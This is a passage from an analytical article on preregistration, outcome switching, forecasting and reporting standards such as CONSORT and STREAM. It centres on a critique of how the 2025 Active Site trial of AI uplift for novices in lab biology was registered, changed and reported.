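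Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* published most of its letters but took 150 days on average. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, but the letters complained only about changes that the reports had not disclosed. NEJM replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. (NEJM also had the best record of the five, with 27 of its 28 primary outcomes reported correctly.)

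COMPare covered a few weeks at a few journals, but larger reviews also find that changes are common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Rates varied so much across the articles that another check could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. Many of the articles did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies may be harmless.

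Switching outcomes does not always make a treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials where this could be determined.

The most striking evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

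The registered trials were also the later ones, so the drop could be due to anything else that changed around 2000, rather than to registration exposing earlier false positives. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch to tougher comparisons, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They could not rule out that routine heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials, and reporting rules had tightened.

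The timing of the registrations weakens the case further. "Registered" here means registered before publication. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so they can't have registered before they began. They may have registered before anyone saw the results, but the study does not establish this.

Their more persuasive finding is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results, they could have presented nearly half of these trials as successes, not far below the 57% of the earlier period. This doesn't prove that earlier researchers chose outcomes this way, but it shows how much room they had to do so.

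### What happened in economics and psychology

In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues tested whether the level of detail in a preregistration matters, using 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Without manipulation, results should not pile up suddenly just on the significant side of the 0.05 threshold. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern, but the 44 articles that also had an analysis plan showed less sign of manipulation and publication bias around the threshold.

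This result fits how preregistration is supposed to work, since a registration that names no test leaves researchers free to choose one later. But researchers decided for themselves whether to write a plan, and careful people may be both more likely to write one and less likely to adjust their analysis to get the results they want. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals required plans.

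The results from psychology are less encouraging. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power calculation. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a drop in false positives. Even so, the comparison is weak evidence that an ordinary preregistration stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data.

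Registered reports look more effective. Van den Akker and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had a positive first result, against 96% of ordinary psychology papers. Researchers may use the format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but 96% is hard to believe in a field where many studies are small.

Poor adherence may explain why ordinary preregistration does so little. Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every departure, and the other 24 had at least one departure they did not fully disclose. The undisclosed changes most often concerned the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies), the same choices that moved the p-value in the invented trial. Some departures were trivial.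 One team recruited 81 children instead of 80, and disclosed it.

### Objections and replies

**Many plans are too vague to bind anyone.** *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published medical trials, of which 13% had registered no clear primary outcome and another 16% had registered only after the study was complete. Claesen and colleagues excluded 11 of the 38 plans they found because they could not identify the final version or because it lacked basic details. A team can test its own plan by writing the analysis code in advance and running it on made-up data. If the programmer has to ask what to do at any point, the plan has a gap there.

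**Researchers change their plans and don't say so,** partly because they are afraid to. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of psychologists who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered reported that problem. Readers and reviewers can help by treating a change that is disclosed and well explained as a sign of care. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording each deviation and its reason as it happens, which is easier than reconstructing them later. It matters a great deal whether a change came before or after unblinding, because a team that tightens its exclusion rule before it knows who was in which arm can't have done so to favour a result.

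But somebody has to compare the plan with the report. In a trial cited by the 2023 review, sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. Assigning the comparison to one named reviewer seems more promising, though the review cites only a feasibility study of this.

**Teams often register after a pilot, and they usually should.** A pilot shows whether a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, which is how Hong and colleagues lost most of their statistical power. The risk is that a team adds the pilot's participants to the main analysis, or calls a disappointing first attempt a pilot after seeing the results. A plan can prevent both by stating how many people took part in the pilot, what the team learned from it and that the pilot data will stay out of the main analysis.

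A trial that takes months to plan and run may test a model that its developer has already replaced, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that its rules do not solve this problem. Preregistration adds little delay, since a short form takes hours to complete. The plan can specify the model version and what the team will do if the developer updates or withdraws it during the trial. A developer that tests one model after another could also register a single plan for the whole series, which would save time and prevent the developer from picking a convenient outcome measure for each new release.

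**Preregistration lets researchers report unplanned findings, provided they label them exploratory.** Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who created AsPredicted, argued in *AsPredicted* (2015) that preregistration ties the hands of reviewers, not of researchers. In a later defence, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021) added that it does not guarantee true findings. The exploratory label tells readers how much statistical confidence a finding deserves. If it also made findings look second-rate, that would be a serious drawback in misuse research, where the most important observation may be one that nobody expected, such as an AI getting several novices past a step that experts had considered a reliable barrier. A developer can still respond to an exploratory finding by tightening its safeguards at once and running a confirmatory trial afterwards.

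These replies mostly call for more work from researchers and reviewers, and the record from medicine suggests that many will not do it unprompted. Preregistration is still useful, because Goldacre and colleagues could not have found the discrepancies without a plan on file.

### What forecasts add

A plan records what researchers will measure but not what results anyone expects, so some teams also collect forecasts before the results are in. *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (2019) reports on a proposal by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues to collect forecasts routinely, to draw on the collective knowledge of a field. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial by Hong and colleagues, registered its plans and collected forecasts.

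Recorded forecasts show how surprising a result is. If biosecurity experts had predicted a risk ratio of 5 for the invented trial, the observed 2.25 would be a reason to worry somewhat less, although it would still be compatible with a large effect. If they had predicted 1.1, the same result would be a reason to worry more. Without a record, either group could say afterwards that they had expected about this much. Forecasts are especially useful when a trial finds no significant difference, because people easily dismiss such a result as obvious.

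Forecasts can also expose a weak design before the trial starts. If forecasters expect 2% of people to succeed in each arm, the team will learn almost nothing from a trial of 80 people and should choose an easier task or a finer measure. It is therefore better to ask forecasters for the success rate in each arm than for the ratio alone. If they give only the ratio, a wrong forecast may mean that the AI helped less than they expected, or only that the task was harder.

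## What did the 2025 Active Site laboratory trial preregister, change and report?

Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial by Hong and colleagues in the summer of 2025. The team registered its primary outcome before participants started and disclosed the changes it made later. It found no significant difference on that outcome, but it could not rule out a sizeable one because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. The evidence that AI helped comes from secondary outcomes and from analyses the team added afterwards, and some summaries of the trial have not distinguished these from the main result.

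### What the participants did

The volunteers had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they worked alone on five tasks that resemble stages of building a virus from genetic material, using low-risk substitutes. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

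The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Active Site's summary post, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that failing any one of them would stop someone from building a virus.

The 77 people in the AI arm could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The 76 people in the internet arm worked behind firewalls that blocked known AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to an arm.

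### Two registrations

The team filed its first registration, AsPredicted number 235922, before participant activities began. According to the paper, it specified the primary outcome and a one-sided z-test.

The second registration, number 249463, holds the statistical analysis plan, which the team filed after the trial had started but before unblinding. The plan defined the main estimand as the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed the core tasks, including those who dropped out or broke the rules. Success at each task was a secondary outcome, and time to success was an exploratory one. The team also wrote its analysis code before unblinding.

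Hong and colleagues describe the trial as "pre-registered" in the abstract, which is true of the main question but not of the full analysis plan. To judge whether the full plan came before unblinding, readers have to trust the team's account of when it unblinded. The paper also omits the dates of both registrations, although Hong and colleagues state that they satisfied CONSORT (2025), the medical checklist, which includes the date as well as the number. The omission is small because the registry dates each entry.

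### What changed, and what the team knew at the time

| Change | When | What the team could have known | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled the error allowed for moving on from the warm-up, and let people who still failed on day 10 move on anyway | Day 2 | Early warm-up results, but not by arm | More people in both arms reach the core tasks |
| Cut the minimum amount of DNA in the cloning task to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | No cloning results | Cloning becomes easier to pass |
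| Cut the virus yield needed for success to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | Everyone's results, but not by arm | More successes at virus production and perhaps on the primary outcome |
| Replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test | In the analysis plan, before unblinding | That few people had succeeded, but not in which arm | Somewhat larger p-values |
| Added a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks | Post hoc | Results by arm | A narrower estimate, for a different question |

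The team made the first four changes before unblinding, but it knew some overall results, which still gives a team some influence over a trial. Lowering the bar for success produces more successes, which usually gives a trial more power.

The change to the required virus yield deserves the closest look because it came last and affects the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues explain that participants received too little of one ingredient to reach the original threshold, and that the researchers set the new one at the yield their own staff achieved. This is a good reason for the change, although a pilot should have exposed the problem. The outcome tables use only the new threshold. Reporting the primary result under both thresholds would have shown readers whether the change affected it.

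Hong and colleagues switched from the z-test to Fisher's test because the z-test is unreliable when there are few successes. The primary outcome was not significant under either test (p = 0.64 with the z-test and 0.76 with Fisher's), but the choice mattered for the cell-culture task, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. The z-test gives p = 0.042 for that difference and Fisher's test gives 0.059. Had the team kept the z-test for its secondary outcomes, it could have reported a significant benefit in cell culture among all participants, and with 95 successes the z-test would have been adequate. Because the team committed to Fisher's test before unblinding, nobody can reasonably suspect it of choosing the test to hide a benefit.

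Participants in the AI arm also gained access to new models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The trial ended on 22 August, so the results mostly reflect the models available in June.

### How well the safeguards worked

An independent statistician assigned participants to arms using random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes at regular intervals through its public "randomness beacon". The team registered in advance the publication times of the numbers it would use. Nobody could have predicted those numbers, and the team could not redraw the assignment until it liked the result. A public program turned the numbers into the assignment, so anyone with the list of participants can run it again and should get the same two arms.

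Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples, but they had no part in the design, scoring or analysis. They mixed samples from both arms before passing them on under coded names. Most scores came from laboratory instruments, which leaves little room for grader bias. The arms worked in separate spaces, which must have made it harder to keep everyone else on site blind to the assignments. Participants unavoidably knew which arm they were in, so the AI could have affected their morale as well as their knowledge.

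A blinded committee of three outsiders decided who had attended regularly enough to count in the supporting analysis. Hong and colleagues thank one of the three for help with the study's design and operations. The main rule was attendance at 35 of the 39 sessions, but anyone who had succeeded at all five tasks also qualified. Inclusion therefore depended partly on success, which an attendance rule should avoid. The exception could have affected only a few people, because only nine completed even the core tasks.

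At the end, the team asked people in the internet arm whether they had used AI. Four admitted they had and seven did not answer, so the true number may be higher.

The analysis code is public, but the paper's data statement lists only the registration appendix and the analysis plan. CONSORT asks authors to state where and how others can get anonymised data on individual participants. Without those data, outsiders cannot use the code to check the results.

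Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, held two of the ten seats on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the study's design or implementation, but they do not say the same about analysis or reporting, which the checklist also covers. They also thank staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models they were testing, for help with the study's design and operations. None of this shows interference, and the team published an inconclusive result in full. But they do not explain on what grounds the board could have refused publication, or whether a funder's objection would have been enough.

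### The registered results

| Outcome | AI arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
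| RNA measurement | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |

All of these p-values are one-sided, as the team had registered. The abstract reports p-values without saying this, and many readers will assume they are two-sided. Two-sided tests would give about 0.75 for the primary outcome, 0.10 for cell culture among all participants and 0.05 for cell culture among regular attenders.

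The last row is the only statistically significant result in the table. It excludes 25 people, of whom two in each arm succeeded and 21 failed. The analysis plan treated the group in this row as supporting evidence only, and the abstract reports the P value of 0.059.

Hong and colleagues did not correct the four secondary outcomes for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, which the p-value of 0.025 does not meet. They argue that a correction would be too conservative because each task tests a distinct laboratory skill. This reasoning is backwards, because Bonferroni is too conservative when tests are closely related.

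A correction for multiple comparisons is meant for results like the one for cell culture, which the abstract presents as the most notable of several task results, even though a reader who cares only about cell culture can read that row alone. The primary outcome doesn't need a correction.

The exploratory analysis of time also favoured the AI arm, where people succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average within the study period (p = 0.02). This makes a real benefit more plausible, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same people doing the same task. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance", a stronger claim than these results support.

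### The estimate that came afterwards

Nine successes were too few to support a firm conclusion, so the team also pooled the results of all five tasks, which had 279 successes in total. It used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. The estimated risk ratio for a "typical" task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval.

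Hong and colleagues label this analysis post hoc. They fitted four versions of the model, chose one by how well it predicted data left out of the fit, and plotted the results of all four. This is a responsible way to report an unplanned analysis, because readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of model.

The upper limit, 2.62, is the same as the primary outcome's, but this interval concerns a typical single task, including the warm-up, while the primary outcome's concerns completing three tasks in a row. Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift per task is "likely modest", but modest gains on each task can add up to a large gain over a whole project. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of success at all three by almost 2.9. The trial's tasks were linked, since people had to succeed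 at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the true multiple would probably be lower.

### What the team expected

The team chose its sample size using success rates from pilot simulations. For the three core tasks, they compare with the results as follows:

| Task | Planned, internet | Planned, AI | Actual, internet | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
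| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With about 75 people per arm, the trial was planned to have a 90% chance of detecting the expected difference. The assumptions behind that plan did not hold, mainly because of cloning, where the team expected AI to help most. Both arms did badly at it, and the AI arm did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues also write that success in cell culture without AI was much higher than anticipated, but they had planned for 53% and the result was 55%.

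The trial ruled out the effect it was looking for when that effect is expressed as a difference in percentage points, the registered estimand, but not when it is expressed as a ratio. The observed difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), which clearly excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. The planned ratio was 2.15, which falls within the interval for the observed ratio, whose upper limit is 2.62.

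Both statements are correct, because so few people succeeded without AI that doubling their number would add less than seven percentage points. The ratio is probably more useful for judging risk. A real attack would be harder than the trial, so the success rate without AI would be even lower, and the trial's percentage-point gain would not predict the gain in a real attack well. However, the trial measured the ratio poorly.

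### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before it was known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast, internet | Median forecast, AI |
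|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than expected and that superforecasters did best, though they warn that the comparison between groups is noisy. The superforecasters were closest on the success rates but not clearly better on uplift. Their medians imply a doubling, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the observed ratio of 0.79. This comparison is crude because it divides one median by another.

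Active Site first approached the forecasters' organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, in August 2025, the last month of the trial, which was too late for the forecasts to improve the design. Earlier forecasts might have improved it, because with 76 people per arm the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference the superforecasters expected.

The survey also measured how much the trial's result changed respondents' views of the danger. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small shift is reasonable because the result was so imprecise. Their estimates also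 moved closer together, but the trial may not be the only reason, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

The forecasters also said how other results would change their risk estimates, which is more useful for the next trial. If a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. These answers come close to preregistering how to interpret a result, which OpenAI did not do in 2024. But they are still opinions, and the forecasters had just overestimated the effect of AI in this trial.

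### How the result was summarised

The abstract begins with the null primary result and both success rates. It concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but was associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is too strong because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, and the second relies on secondary and post-hoc results. The discussion section is more cautious, noting that the low number of successes limits what the trial can show.

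In its post, Active Site put more weight on a "positive trend". It also gave the primary result as 5% against 7% and, in the next sentence, a best estimate of uplift "between 0.69x and 2.4x". This is the most misleading passage in the team's own reporting, because a reader would take that range for the uncertainty around the primary result. The registered interval is 0.24 to 2.62, which extends much lower. The post's range looks like a version of the post-hoc Bayesian interval, though the numbers differ from those in the paper and the post does not explain where they come from. A single clause explaining the range would have fixed the problem.

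The post's other headline figure is that the AI arm did better at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports higher success in four of five tasks. These figures are compatible because the post breaks each task into steps. In cloning, for example, the AI arm did better at every step except the last, which defines success.

The post's count of 17 steps is harder to reproduce. The paper lists 22 steps for the four main tasks, or 18 without the four that record only that someone started. Leaving out another step, which records a failed attempt at cell culture, would give 17, but the post doesn't list its steps. The paper also reports that 10 people in each arm reached an intermediate milestone in virus production, so the AI arm was not ahead on every intermediate measure.

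Even with an agreed list, 16 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so a group that leads early tends to lead at later steps too. A better analysis in the paper uses the furthest step each person reached in each task. It estimates the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. With the weak starting assumptions the team used, those figures correspond roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04.

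Outside readers disagreed mainly about why AI had not helped more. Some took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or know-how gained only through practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations because it tested whether AI access changed success, not why people failed.

### A second look at the cloning task

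In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated that question using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, focused on choosing the right materials, a step in the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues recoded whether people in the AI arm had chosen the correct materials, based on what each person used in their last attempt. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones. Under the new coding, 33 had chosen correctly, and four of those then used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original coding implied a success rate of only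 21%, which made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the main obstacle.

The reanalysis makes a good case that bad advice from the AI contributed to the failures. It also reports that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. But the registered result doesn't change, because the same 12 people still succeeded at cloning. Learning whether AI users chose worse materials than other people would require the same recount for the internet arm. Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that some of those who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work anyway.

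The reanalysts also chose the new coding after the results were known, and they had a view on the question. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio a week earlier, argued that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor defence against misuse, and Mak co-wrote both pieces. Hong and colleagues thank two of the four reanalysts for help with the original trial. The recount is still credible, because it rests on a specific coding problem that anyone with the notebooks could check. It also weakens the claim about 16 of 17 steps, since requesting the correct materials is one of the steps in the paper's list.

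### Righetti's lessons

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, drew five lessons from it in a February 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The first is that such trials are too slow for commercial release schedules. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models appeared while this trial was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster benchmarks are still a good guide. As Righetti notes, this would work only where a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not work for models that anyone can download and keep.

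The second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, but it also took four people more than a year. The third lesson is that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, so researchers should start piloting them now.

Fourth, a trial may underestimate what AI can do for a determined user. Righetti points out that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though pictures might have helped the models diagnose problems. The trial's data give this idea little support so far, since people who used the AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. Righetti also recommends transparent methods and registered predictions, so that policymakers can interpret a trial's findings.

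The last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, and think in advance about which results would require their use. Righetti mentions a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find, but does not propose it as a threshold. A repeat of this trial could register a threshold and the interval that would count as ruling it out. With about 76 people per arm and a success rate near 6% without AI, the repeat could probably rule out a gain of 15 points if AI made no difference, but not a doubling of the success rate.

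## Which reporting standards apply to uplift studies?

No safety institute or standards body appears to have issued a reporting standard for uplift studies. Researchers can borrow medicine's checklists for randomized trials, which cover most of what readers need but little that is specific to AI or misuse. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, does not cover uplift trials. A set of 33 guidelines from 2026 does, but nobody has yet shown that following it improves a study, and its strict significance threshold is poorly suited to misuse research.

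### What a checklist can and cannot do

Reporting standards exist to let readers judge a study for themselves. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's line that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". For example, if an uplift study leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions, readers can ask whether that changed the result only if the report mentions the exclusion.

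A study can meet a reporting standard and still be badly designed. The CONSORT group warns against using its checklist to rate a trial's quality. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, a companion checklist for trial protocols, similarly warns that the protocol of a badly designed trial can satisfy every item by fully describing the trial's flaws. An uplift study with ten people per arm and a task that nobody could finish might therefore satisfy every item, but readers could see from the report that it proved nothing.

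Some evidence suggests that checklists improve reporting. CONSORT's developers cite a review of 16,604 medical trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. They add that this doesn't prove CONSORT was the cause, and careful journals may be more likely to endorse it. Endorsement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Goldacre and colleagues checked five journals that had all endorsed CONSORT, and most of the trial reports still had undisclosed discrepancies.

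### What CONSORT and SPIRIT require

CONSORT covers the report of a finished trial in 30 items. SPIRIT covers the protocol, which researchers write before anyone enrols, in 34. For an uplift study, these CONSORT requirements matter most:

- **Registration and plans (items 2 and 3).** The report must give the registry, the number and the date, and state where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.
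- **Changes (item 10).** It must list important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, with reasons.
- **Outcomes (item 14).** It must define each primary and secondary outcome, including how and when the team measured it. "Completed the procedure" is too vague without a deadline and a standard for success. OpenAI's 2024 study would have failed this item because it named no primary outcome.
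- **Who counts (items 21 and 22).** It must give the numbers assigned, analysed and excluded in each arm, and explain the exclusions.
- **What happened in each arm (item 24).** It must describe what participants actually received, including any other care. In an uplift study, "other care" would include a chatbot that someone in the internet arm used at home.
- **Results (item 26).** It must give an effect size and a measure of precision for every planned outcome. If the outcome is yes or no, it must give both the absolute and the relative effect. Active Site's trial shows why both matter, since it ruled out a gain of 21.6 percentage points but not a doubling of the success rate.

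SPIRIT also requires researchers to state in the protocol what other care the trial permits or prohibits. For an uplift study, this means defining "internet only", including whether it covers search engines that write AI summaries. The protocol must also state when anyone may unblind a participant, who will see interim results, and what authority the funders have over design, conduct, analysis and reporting. A SPIRIT protocol would have required Hong and colleagues to spell out their funders' authority over analysis and reporting before they had results.

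SPIRIT also offers a precedent for keeping parts of a protocol secret. It recommends that researchers put some details of the randomization in a separate document that the staff who enrol participants cannot see, so that those staff cannot predict the next assignment. A misuse study could do the same with hazardous steps, provided the public protocol states that the separate document exists.

### What the AI extensions add

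CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 CONSORT checklist to medical trials of AI tools. It adds 14 items, according to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). Researchers must describe the instructions and skills that users need, the setting, and how the tool's inputs and outputs are handled. They must also report the algorithm's version, the policy on updates and how people interact with the AI. SPIRIT-AI requires a plan for most of this before the trial starts.

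An uplift report needs to describe how participants used the model, because a chatbot that is useless to someone who types one vague question can be very helpful to someone who uploads photographs and asks follow-up questions. It also needs to list the model versions they used, because participants may gain access to newer models partway through a study, as they did in Active Site's trial.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) checked 65 trials of medical AI against CONSORT-AI, and the median report met 90% of the items. But reports often omitted the algorithm's version, whether others could get the tool or its code, or any reference to a protocol. Another team would need these details to repeat the trial, so a report can score 90% and still be too incomplete to replicate. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed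 or required CONSORT-AI.

The extension also predates modern chatbots, so its developers had little experience with them to draw on. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* reports that as late as 2024, a review found only five published trials of language models in health care.

### Where medical checklists fit badly

Some CONSORT items make little sense in a misuse study. CONSORT requires researchers to report harms as well as benefits, but in a misuse study the "benefit" to a participant is the danger being measured. The study itself could also harm someone, for example through a laboratory injury or by teaching a participant something hazardous. A clear report would put harms caused by the study and the measured uplift under different headings.

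Participants can't be blind to whether they have a chatbot, so researchers should state this and describe how they blinded graders and analysts instead. The items on patient involvement and care after the trial have no obvious equivalent in uplift studies. Under SPIRIT, researchers mark an irrelevant item as not applicable and explain why, which is better than leaving it out.

Information hazards cause a more serious conflict. Under CONSORT, a report should describe the intervention in enough detail to replicate it and state where others can get participants' data. In a misuse study, the task instructions and chat transcripts may be the most dangerous documents the team has. CONSORT has no item for material withheld on security grounds, so a team that follows it still has to decide how to report what it withheld.

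The medical checklists also give little guidance on how participants differ from the people they stand in for. An uplift study can't enrol terrorists the way a drug trial enrols patients who have the disease. CONSORT covers this problem only under eligibility and limitations, although the choice of stand-ins may affect the result more than any choice of statistical test.

### What STREAM covers, and what it leaves out

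*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report must give |
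|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to, and what score would count as reassuring or alarming |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, how graders worked and how well they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and efforts to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores with uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
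| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, and any disagreements |

The last group is the most useful for uplift studies because CONSORT has little like it. A developer must state what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating and whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. It must also disclose how long its safety team had to consider the results before release. Unlike most medical trial reports, a developer's report often has to justify a product launch. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if an independent party has seen them and the report includes that party's statement.

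McCaslin and colleagues limited the first version to benchmarks in chemistry and biology. They explain that uplift studies use different methods that need further reporting items, and that their team had limited capacity. The 28 criteria don't cover random assignment, dropout or AI use by participants who weren't assigned it. A developer could therefore meet every criterion for its benchmarks and report very little about its uplift trial.

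This matters because the decision may rest on the uplift trial. In STREAM's example of good reporting, an invented company calls its uplift study the "primary evidence" for its conclusion. The company would raise the model's risk rating if it saw any three of five warning signs, one of which is a gain of at least 30 percentage points among novices. That threshold is only illustrative, but the gain of 21.6 points that Active Site planned its trial around would have fallen below it.

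An appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting how the team chose its task, what it meant by "novice", how it recruited participants, what training they had in using AI, and which safeguards were active. It also recommends reporting how the team monitored rule-breaking and what it found.

The interviews show why these details matter. Participants often used the AI less than researchers expected, while some relied on it so heavily that they neglected the internet. Training only the AI arm could inflate the measured uplift by teaching its members something about the subject, so the appendix suggests training both arms, as Active Site did. Many interviewees strongly doubted that written planning tasks, like those in OpenAI's 2024 study, are a good substitute for a realistic attack.

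STREAM does not appear to have a later version that covers human studies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the standard, still uses the first version.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) offers a checklist that may help with the internet arm. It covers studies that measure how well people do on a test so that others can compare an AI's score with theirs. The paper applies the checklist to 115 such studies and finds shortcomings in their methods. These studies have no AI arm, so the checklist can't replace one written for trials.

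### What safety institutes have published

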